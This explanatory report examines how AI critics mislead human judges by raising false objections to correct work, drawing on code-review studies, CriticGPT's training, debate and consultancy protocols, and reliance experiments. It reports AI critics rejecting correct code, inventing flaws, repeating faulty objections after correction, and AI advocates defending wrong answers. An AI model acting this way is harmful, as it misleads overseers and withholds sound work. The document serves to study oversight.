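# When a persuasive AI critic leads human judges to wrong conclusions

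## A human judge, an AI answer and an AI critic

An AI critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and reports flaws in the answer. Software companies use critics to comment on new code, and AI developers use them to help the people who grade the output of other models. A good critic points out mistakes that a person would have missed. But critics also report mistakes that do not exist, and a person who believes such a report may reject correct work.

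Suppose a programmer is reviewing a colleague's change to an online shop's software. The new code correctly calculates the average price of the items in an order, and a check four lines before the calculation turns away empty orders. The reviewer is about to approve the change when an AI critic comments that an empty order will make the program divide by zero and crash. The comment names the line and proposes a fix. The warning sounds right because empty orders do crash programs of this kind, so the reviewer rejects the change without scrolling up to see the check.

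Developers meet comments like this in practice. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,791 comments that AI agents left on open-source projects. It includes a close reading of 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but nobody had marked it as resolved. In 67 of these the developer answered that the agent was wrong, and in another 12 that the code already dealt with the problem. One developer pointed to a check four lines above. Another was told that a change had removed some setup steps, and explained that those steps had never existed. These are only the mistakes that developers caught. A developer who believed a false comment would probably have edited the code and closed the thread, and the study counts a closed thread as a sign that the comment was useful.

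*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company. One said that some AI comments make no sense but "superficially" seem to, so people change the code and introduce problems. This is one person's account and doesn't show how often this happens. In the survey that followed, 35% of those asked said they ran into inaccurate AI comments at least half the time.

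### Why people use AI critics

Much of the research on critics grew out of a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into two parts. In the first, people compare answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and developers fit a "reward model" that turns these preferences into a score for any answer. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

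$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. In the second part, developers adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The model therefore learns to produce the answers raters prefer, which are the right answers only to the extent that raters can tell which answers are right.

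McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, called this a fundamental limit of RLHF and wrote that models had already passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help. By 2026 specialists had the same difficulty. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent solved 49, but the expert evaluators, who had no AI critic to mislead them, at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When the evaluators consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answers turned out to be right.

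A wider audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems when physicists re-examined six physics benchmarks. Many of the faults came from automatic graders that failed to recognise equivalent formulas, which has little to do with human judgment. But on one benchmark of 50 questions written by specialists in condensed matter theory, the auditors had to repair the question or its reference solution in 29 cases and threw out one question.

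Code review has a different problem, which is volume. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues on this point, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Most had used AI to help with reviews, and most of those developers thought it improved their reviews, but the developers who used it had no less trouble keeping up.

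Developers can avoid some human rating by having another model compare answers, or by training on tasks where a program can check the answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, many systems still keep some human supervision to anchor quality. A critic is meant to improve the remaining human judgment.

The idea assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the answer, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI spelled out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). For example, it is easier to verify a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it. The team trained early critics to help human evaluators find flaws in short summaries. Evaluators who saw up to eight machine-written criticisms of each summary found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. When a summary's writer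 had deliberately planted a flaw, 45% of the assisted evaluators found it, compared with 27% of the others.

Assisted evaluators also gave lower marks. On summaries written by a model, the average fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from these figures alone whether the lower marks reflected valid criticisms of poor summaries or misleading criticisms of good ones. This doubt is serious because they had set up the critic to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect. As a check, they asked the people who wrote the deliberately flawed summaries to judge the criticisms that evaluators had submitted. These writers considered 71% valid with assistance and 73% without. But assisted evaluators submitted more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 by calculation from the published figures.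 Every summary in this check had a flaw, so the check could not show how often a critic turns people against a summary that has none.

### Terms and outcomes

The *judge* is the person who decides whether an answer is right, such as a rater, a code reviewer or a participant in an experiment. Some studies give this role to a model, called an *AI judge*. The *critic* is the AI model that reports flaws to the judge.

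A *false objection* is a reported flaw that does not exist, such as the division by zero in the online shop. Researchers also call these "hallucinated" critiques or bugs, and *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of AI code review at the software company Atlassian, uses the phrase "plausible yet incorrect feedback". *False reassurance* is the opposite fault, in which the AI does not mention a real flaw or defends a wrong answer.

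| | The verdict is right | The verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | The judge accepts it | The judge rejects it; a false objection can cause this |
| **The answer is wrong** | The judge rejects it; a true objection can help | The judge accepts it; false reassurance can cause this |

A *misled verdict* is a wrong verdict that the judge would have got right without the AI. A reviewer who wrongly rejects the shop's code, and would have done so anyway, has not been misled.

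The definition also makes misled verdicts hard to count, because nobody can judge the same answer for the first time both with and without the critic. Experiments usually compare a group that has the critic's help with a group that doesn't. The difference in accuracy between the groups equals the share of verdicts that the critic corrected minus the share that it spoiled. A gain of five percentage points could mean that the critic corrected 5% of verdicts and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20% and spoiled 15%. Reporting results separately for right and wrong answers helps distinguish these cases, because false objections spoil verdicts on right answers.

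A judge can reach the right verdict because of a false objection. If the shop's code had contained some other bug, the reviewer would have been right to reject it, but the stated reason would still have been false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers studying AI oversight have mostly examined whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision, and much less often whether they find the actual error.

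How much harm a wrongly rejected answer does depends on the use. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* works through an example with AI models that check other work. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, overseers given a detailed trace of how the work was done missed 7 fewer errors but rejected 105 more correct items. The trace is therefore worth using only if missing an error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting correct work. These rates come from AI overseers, and human judges may behave differently.

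Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in training, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But rejecting a right answer does more harm when raters compare two answers, as in RLHF, because a rater who believes a false objection to the better answer will choose the worse one.

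### Consultancy, debate and the courts

A *protocol* is a fixed set of rules for who speaks, what they must show and how the judge decides. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. Nobody argues against it, so the judge has to find any weakness alone. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and each is meant to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would not have noticed.

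Courts have long faced a similar choice. In an *adversarial procedure*, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge or jury decides between their cases. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, the decision maker or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence. The parties can respond to it, but they do not control what the court examines. Debate is close to the adversarial model, and consultancy resembles a trial at which only one side appears. A critic with no side to defend is more like a court-appointed expert.

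The comparison is useful because a court often asks a lay person to rely on someone who knows far more. A juror who hears a chemist explain a blood test cannot repeat the test, and has to go by the explanation, the chemist's manner and whatever the other side says. A rater reading an objection to a long proof is in much the same position. Psychologists have also run experiments on legal procedures for decades. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, discusses work from the 1970s in which John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures and claimed that the adversarial one was better at establishing facts.

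The lessons from courts are limited, mainly because an AI critic is much easier to test than a witness. A lawyer can question an expert about past cases, but cannot have the same expert testify in a thousand trials where everyone already knows the truth. Developers can do almost that with a critic. Recchia and colleagues assembled questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, along with some solutions that experts had confirmed and others with known errors. If a critic criticizes too many of the sound solutions, its developers can retrain it and run the test again.

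Known answers are scarce in the hardest fields, however, and sometimes they are wrong. The experts marked only 222 of the 319 items in the medical part of that collection as reliable. The physicists who had to correct their own solutions also show that experts' answers can be wrong.

Because an AI critic can be copied, developers can put identical copies before different judges and learn which protocol works best. No court could run that experiment with a human expert. But a company may also use one critic for thousands of reviews at once. If that critic tends to object to a harmless way of writing code, every reviewer gets the same false objection, and asking a second reviewer gives less protection than it would if each had a different critic.

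Trials have purposes besides accuracy. Crombag notes that the participants in those early experiments consistently preferred adversarial procedures, whatever the custom in their own country. This preference matters to a court, which needs the parties to accept its decisions, but it is weak evidence about which protocol helps a rater find a bug.

### Defending a wrong answer and attacking a right one

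Many AI experiments test an advocate for a wrong answer. In a typical consultancy experiment, researchers assign the AI an answer at random and see whether the judge accepts it when it is wrong. Fewer experiments test a critic that attacks a right answer. Even experiments with critics tend to use flawed work. The check by Saunders and colleagues relied on planted errors, and McAleese and colleagues evaluated their critic, CriticGPT, mainly on code with known bugs. Such tests measure whether a critic finds real flaws, but they provide much less evidence about cases like the online shop, where the critic talked the reviewer out of approving correct code.

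Results from cases where an AI defends a wrong answer may not hold where an AI critic attacks a correct one. Someone who defends a wrong answer has to make all of it look sound, because a judge who spots a single error can reject it. A critic only has to raise one doubt, and to dismiss it the judge has to establish that the flaw is absent. This is quick if the critic names an input and the judge can run the code, but slow if the critic objects that the program might fail under heavy load.

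An AI assigned to defend an answer it would not have chosen may also argue differently from a critic that has made an honest mistake. Elasky and colleagues instead let their critic agree or disagree with the answer. They report that this helped AI judges reject wrong answers without leading the critic to invent objections to right ones. All their judges were models, so the study doesn't show how people would have responded.

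False objections also make up a larger share of a critic's objections as the answers improve. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, and a critic objects to every wrong answer but also to one right answer in ten. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong and 980 are right, so the critic raises 20 true objections and 98 false ones. A judge who believed them all would reject nearly five right answers for every wrong one.

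## Why AI critics raise false objections

The number of false objections a critic raises depends partly on how readily it comments. Suppose a critic reads a program with four real bugs and finds ten places that might be wrong, including all four bugs. If it reports only the two it rates most likely, and both are real, it raises no false objections but leaves two bugs unreported. If it reports all ten, it catches every bug but raises six false objections. Reporting all ten instead of two lowers *precision*, the share of a critic's objections that are true, from 100% to 40%, and raises *recall*, the share of real flaws that the critic reports, from 50% to 100%.

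Developers can move a critic along this trade-off by changing its instructions, its training or how they select its output. A more capable critic, or one that can run the program, may do better on both measures. So some false objections come from a low threshold for commenting, and others from misreading the work.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 in 2024 to help the people who rated ChatGPT's code. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but McAleese and colleagues described its training in enough detail to show where in training the trade-off arises.

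Contractors began by planting subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In one case, a contractor changed code meant to create several separate lists so that it repeated a single list, and editing one would alter them all. The contractors wrote an explanation of each bug, as if reporting it in a code review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

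The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included every severe problem, whether it caught the planted bug, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. Because contractors had planted the bug themselves, they knew whether a critique had caught it, but they had to work out for themselves whether its other claims, such as a warning about an obscure library function, were true. The ratings therefore measured recall more reliably than precision, and a convincing false claim could go unpenalized.

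OpenAI then trained a reward model on the contractors' overall rankings and used it to train the critic through RLHF. Most of the code in this training contained a planted bug, so the critic rarely saw code that needed no criticism. This may have made it more likely to object, although McAleese and colleagues did not test that. They found that critics trained only on code without planted bugs performed much worse, and suspected that the contractors' ratings were less consistent when there was no known bug to look for.

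The last step was a search. For each answer, the system made the critic quote passages and comment on them, sampled 28 critiques in this way, and selected among them by this score:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward model score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

Suppose a short critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlighted passages, and a long one has a reward score of 1.4 and five passages. With the modifier at zero, the short critique scores higher, 2.0 to 1.4. With the modifier at 0.3, the long one scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the modifier therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more real flaws but also contain more false objections and nitpicks.

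McAleese and colleagues tried four settings and used one that highlighted four passages on average. A developer can change the setting without retraining the critic, but the team did not know which setting would help raters most. To find out, they would have had to collect human ratings and train a model separately at each setting, which would have cost too much.

At the setting the team used, CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT did when asked for a critique, but much more often than human reviewers did. The team also tested contractors working with CriticGPT, giving them a form already filled with its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own, but more than those written by people working alone.

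The contractors thus removed some false objections but let others through, even though they could run the code and consult reference manuals. People working without the critic raised fewer false objections, so some contractors appear to have accepted ones they would not have raised themselves. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's public summary of the work, acknowledges that raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic invented.

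### Answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. A version of CriticGPT without the search step critiqued each one, and whenever it named a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater separately checked "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The team concluded that the critic had found hundreds of errors that the first raters had missed.

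Many of these were probably real errors, but the gap between 24% and 6% does not show how many, partly because the two figures describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic named a problem, while the check without critiques was not limited to such answers. If the critic tended to pick out weaker answers, a second rater would have marked down more of them even without seeing a critique.

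Saunders and colleagues faced a harder problem, because a true objection and a persuasive false one both lower the rating. If the critic named a problem in each of 100 answers, perhaps 24 had serious flaws and the reviewers recognised them all, or perhaps only 12 did and the reviewers also believed false objections to 12 others. Both cases produce the same 24%. Nobody had independently established which answers were flawed, so the only evidence of an error was the reviewer's verdict, which the critique may have distorted.

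In the other 76% of cases, the critique did not substantially lower the rating, so the reviewers did not accept every objection. Some of the objections in those cases may have been false and others true but trivial, and reviewers may have dismissed some serious ones. Rating the same answers with and without critiques would remove the difference in selection, but measuring how many raters the critic misled would require answers already known to be right or wrong.

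### Why critics find fault with correct work

A low bar for commenting explains why a critic reports doubtful suspicions, but not how they arise. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution, and asked them to judge whether the code met the requirements without being able to run it. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and propose a fix.

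With the longer instructions, GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy solutions on a larger set of tasks, down from 19, but it rejected 451 correct solutions, up from 184. That is roughly 14 extra wrong rejections for each buggy solution it stopped accepting. The instructions asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the reasoning in the explanation is unlikely to have caused the change. Merely asking for an explanation and a fix seems to have made GPT-4o object on weaker evidence.

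The effect varied by model. On the first set of tasks, the share of correct solutions rejected rose from 26% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 26% to 34% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mistral Small, a smaller open model, rejected slightly fewer correct solutions when it had to explain itself, but more when it also had to propose a fix. All five models are now old, and current ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

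Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% on an imaginary boundary error, such as stopping a count one step early, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the false objections claimed that the program would give wrong results, which a reviewer can't dismiss as a matter of taste.

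AI critics sometimes report flaws that have no basis in the code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), hallucination was the most common reason for rejecting correct code, accounting for 33% of the wrong rejections. The models criticised statements that did not appear in the function, or complained that a feature was missing when the code included it. In other cases, they objected to code they could not see, such as parts of Java's standard library. In a few cases the model was right, because the code had a bug that the tests had missed. The accuracy of a measured rate of false objections therefore depends on the tests used to decide which code is correct.

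Training can also reward invented flaws. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check mathematical proofs by listing their problems and then giving a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had already scored the same proofs. As Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain, a response in the right format earned a reward that depended only on the scores:

$$R = 1 - |\text{model's score} - \text{expert's score}|$$

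Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case. A model that also gave 0.5 would receive the full reward of 1, whether it noticed the missing case or overlooked it and invented an algebra mistake. The formula therefore did not discourage false objections to flawed proofs as long as the score was right, though inventing a flaw in a perfect proof and giving it 0.5 would halve the reward.

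To address this, DeepSeek trained another model to rate whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the proof checker's reward by that rating. The average rating of the proof checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the same model used in the reward, so some of the gain may reflect analyses that earned higher ratings without being more truthful.

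### How often recent critics object to right answers

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested could agree with an answer but still raised some false objections. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids, 0.8% of one critic's decisions and 1.7% of another's were objections to a correct answer. On programming contest problems, the figure ranged from 3.0% to 10.7%.

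These percentages count all decisions, including those on wrong answers, where an objection would have been justified. The table splits the decisions by whether the answer was right, using figures calculated from the published rates.

| Critic | Task | Right answers it rejected | Wrong answers it rejected | Share of its rejections that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grid puzzles | 1% | 78% | 3% |
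| Claude Opus 4.6 | Grid puzzles | 3% | 49% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming contests | 4% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming contests | 5% | 73% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming contests | 16% | 63% | 33% |

The puzzle figures come from about 120 puzzles for each critic, and the two critics made only one and two false objections respectively. The contest figures come from nearly 1,000 problems each. Every critic reviewed answers from another copy of the same model, so the table doesn't compare the critics on the same answers. Qwen3.5-35B rejected only about one in six right answers, but a third of its rejections were mistaken because most of the answers were right.

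These rates probably underestimate how often a critic's reasons are false. A critic that rejected a wrong answer for an invented reason still counted as correct. In the published instructions for one of the programming runs, the critic was also told to agree with any reasonable solution, and it would lose if it objected to one that the judge found correct. A critic told only to find flaws has less reason to withhold objections.

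Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how plausible false claims can look. A false rule for a grid puzzle usually conflicts with one of the examples, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who isn't running it. In one contest problem, a critic traced a correct program by hand but left out a step that lowered a counter at the end of each loop. It reported that the program would print −1 instead of the required 3. The program printed 3 and passed all ten tests. When the model defending the program pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its faulty trace.

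Puzzle critics made simpler mistakes. One found the correct rule, predicted a row identical to the one in the answer, and then misread a 6 in that answer as a 7. It objected that the answer contained an illegal colour, and kept objecting after the other model quoted the row again.

AI judges can invent flaws as well. One rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, citing an indexing bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. It had been instructed to construct its own counterexample. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that instructions encouraging scepticism greatly increased wrong rejections without reducing wrong acceptances by as much. GPT-4o's results with longer instructions followed a similar pattern.

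Reviews of scientific papers are harder to score, because no test can settle whether most criticisms are fair. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers only the text of each paper, but every model they tested still sometimes commented on figures. Those comments are suspect because the models couldn't see the figures. This happened less than once in every 20 papers. The count leaves out false criticisms of the text itself, so it doesn't show how often AI reviewers raise false objections overall.

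In a broader comparison, the team scored reviews from 1 to 5 by how well the comments agreed with those of human reviewers, after filtering out human comments that seemed wrong. Human reviewers averaged 3.55, GPT-5.2 scored 3.91, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 3.30. Human reviewers also raise false objections. In 76% of the papers, the team classified as incorrect at least one reviewer comment that the authors had disputed. This figure is rough, since doctoral students who checked a sample agreed with only about two-thirds of such classifications.

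The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members rated the reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also rated them higher for containing technical errors (by 0.22 points) and for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38), although the system had checked each draft for unsupported claims before producing the final review. These ratings are opinions from people who chose to respond, and some authors will have disliked criticism that was correct.

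### Code reviewers tuned for precision

Developers who use a critic every day tend to care more about false alarms than researchers who test it on planted bugs. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI staff describe a code reviewer that deliberately gives up some recall, because developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. They want a comment to appear only when its expected value is positive:

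$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a real bug would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right exceeds about 21%. If the bug would take only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A critic should therefore report a doubtful suspicion about a serious bug but not an equally doubtful one about a minor bug. The calculation must also include the damage done when a developer believes a false alarm and changes correct code.

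Developers can use written instructions to adjust the balance between catching problems and avoiding false alarms. These can range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. When Trębacz and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the lines that had changed, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. A critic that can open the other files is less likely to report a check as missing when one of them contains it.

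They set the balance differently for automatic checks during training, where they accept over-sensitive checkers to catch as many mistakes as possible. A program can process thousands of false alarms, but a developer would tire of them. They advise against using the same checker both in training and with developers.

Evidence about precision in daily use is mostly indirect. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but the share of correct comments could be higher or lower, because a developer may act on a false objection or ignore a true one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Teams would then be falsely reassured about the errors that the reviewer misses because of its reduced recall.

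Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the reported bugs to remove false ones, and rank the rest by severity. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview*, the documentation for a related tool, states that the tool independently reproduces and verifies every finding it reports. With this kind of filtering, a developer can let a critic flag even weak suspicions at first and still show people only the objections that pass a check.

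Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true rate of false objections could be higher, because engineers may not mark findings they ignore or false findings they believe.

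## How a false objection becomes a wrong verdict

A false objection does no harm if the judge dismisses it. How often a critic misleads judges therefore depends on what share of its objections are false and how well judges can tell them from true ones.

### How many objections are true

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are flawed, $r$ the critic's recall, and $f$ the share of good answers to which it raises a false objection. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the critic raises at most one objection per answer, and that its objections to flawed answers always name a real flaw. It then raises true objections to a share $rp$ of all answers and false objections to a share $f(1-p)$. The chance that an objection is true, which is the critic's precision, is

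$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. It finds 80% of the flaws and objects to 25% of the good answers, so it raises 16 true objections and 20 false ones. Only 44% of its objections are true, although it finds most of the flaws and leaves most of the good answers alone.

The same critic's objections would be true 76% of the time if half the answers were flawed, but only 14% of the time if 5% were flawed. A developer who tests a critic on a collection with many flawed answers will therefore overestimate how much people can trust its objections in ordinary use, where fewer answers are flawed.

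Recent AI code reviewers show the same effect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were labelled wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes and 2 of the 35 correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and much cheaper model, rejected 20 wrong changes and 7 correct ones.

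In this sample, 94% of Opus's rejections and 74% of Haiku's were justified. But the team had deliberately chosen many wrong changes. They estimated that about 17% of all Django changes that pass the standard tests are wrong. At that rate, the formula implies that 65% of Opus's rejections and 27% of Haiku's would be justified.

These figures are rough, because two wrong rejections out of 35 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%, which would put Opus's precision between 87% and 36%. The labels are also open to dispute, since the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Most of the wrong rejections rested on objections to behaviour that the project's official fix shares. A reviewer who had that fix could dismiss such an objection at once, but in ordinary work no official fix exists yet.

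### How many false objections a judge must discard

In the invented example, a judge who believes every objection accepts the 4 flawed answers that the critic missed and rejects 20 good ones, making 24 errors. An unaided judge who caught half the flawed answers and wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones would make 14 errors.

| Judge | Flawed answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Total errors |
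|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the critic | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Believes every objection | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Accepts every answer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Keeps 90% of true objections and discards 58% of false ones | 5.6 | 8.4 | 14 |

When fewer than half of a critic's objections are true, a judge who believes them all makes more errors than one who accepts every answer unread. This assumes that rejecting a correct answer counts the same as accepting a wrong one. By the Django estimates, a team that acted on every objection from Opus would make fewer errors than one that accepted every change, while a team that did the same with Haiku at medium effort would make more.

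The last row of the table shows what a judge has to do to break even. If $k$ is the share of true objections that the judge keeps and $b$ the share of false ones that the judge believes, then

$$\text{errors} = 20 - 16k + 20b$$

A judge who keeps 90% of the true objections still accepts 5.6 flawed answers on average. To make no more than 14 errors in total, this judge can believe at most 8.4 of the 20 false objections, and so must discard at least 58% of them. The required share is 50% for a judge who keeps every true objection and 70% for one who keeps only 75% of them.

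The case for using the critic is stronger when missing a flaw does more harm than rejecting a good answer. In this example, even a judge who believes everything the critic says does better than an unaided judge if missing a flaw is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting a good answer.

The calculation also assumes that judges who have a critic stop looking for flaws themselves. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 professional developers, suggests that this is close to true. The researchers planted problems in short programs and gave some developers a review by GPT-4 as a starting point. GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. Those who had a review added few of the planted problems that GPT-4 had missed, and they commented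 mostly on the lines it had pointed to.

These developers also kept most of the issues GPT-4 had written, on average 7.1 of the 8.8 in each review. The researchers did not sort the issues into true and false ones, so this does not show that the developers believed false objections. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues as less severe than the planted problems. A critic can thus do harm without persuading anyone of anything false, by drawing attention away from the part of the program that contains the serious bug.

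### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers often test how well people filter AI advice by asking them to decide, showing them the advice, and letting them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative results into four outcomes.

| First decision and advice | The person keeps the first decision | The person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision right, advice wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
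| Decision wrong, advice right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

When the advice agrees with the first decision, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Over-reliance in this table is the same as a misled verdict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the term more broadly for accepting any incorrect AI advice. That definition also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone, so over-reliance figures from different studies are not always comparable.

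Two rates summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep a right decision when the advice is wrong, and relative AI reliance is the share who give up a wrong decision when the advice is right:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

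Suppose 50 reviewers have decided to approve a correct program when a critic raises a false objection. If 30 keep their decision and 20 reverse it, relative self-reliance is 60%. For a judge initially inclined to accept every answer, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are the two rates that make up the filter in the invented example, so breaking even requires a relative AI reliance of 90% and a relative self-reliance of 58%.

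*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) scores people by dividing the rate at which they follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong score 1. The judge who breaks even in the example scores 0.90/0.42, or about 2.1. Anyone who scores below 1.25 would do better to ignore that critic and accept everything.

Cruder measures can hide the problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also gives a formula for the "switch fraction", how often people adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. A high value could mean that people follow good advice or that they follow all advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that, for answers on a scale, researchers use the "weight of advice", which measures how far people move towards the AI's answer. For example, a rater who first gives a summary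 6, sees the AI give it 2, and settles on 5 has moved a quarter of the way. This measure also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

### People who read a wrong fact check

The most direct test of a false objection used political news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 published headlines, half of them true. Some participants read a fact check by ChatGPT under each headline, while a control group saw the headlines alone. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It also called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about most of the other true ones.

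Belief in those four true headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to read the fact checks than in the control group. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so the fact checks probably caused the difference. The effect was larger among people who would otherwise have believed the headlines, because a false objection can't talk anyone out of a headline they already disbelieve. If 60% of people would have believed a headline, a fall of 12.75 points means that about one in five of them changed their minds.

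ChatGPT's true objections had less effect than its false ones. DeVerna and colleagues reported no significant fall in belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified. Overall, the fact checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

Four headlines are a small basis for a general conclusion, and the team had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants also had little to check the objection against, whereas a code reviewer can often run the program. Still, this experiment reports separately on true statements that an AI wrongly called false, while most others combine them with other cases.

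*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5 and 80 crowdworkers. Each worker judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation from ChatGPT were right 74% of the time. ChatGPT's own answers were right for 78% of the claims.

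| | Claims that ChatGPT got right | Claims that ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without help | 61% correct | 49% correct |
| Workers with ChatGPT's explanation | 87% correct | 35% correct |

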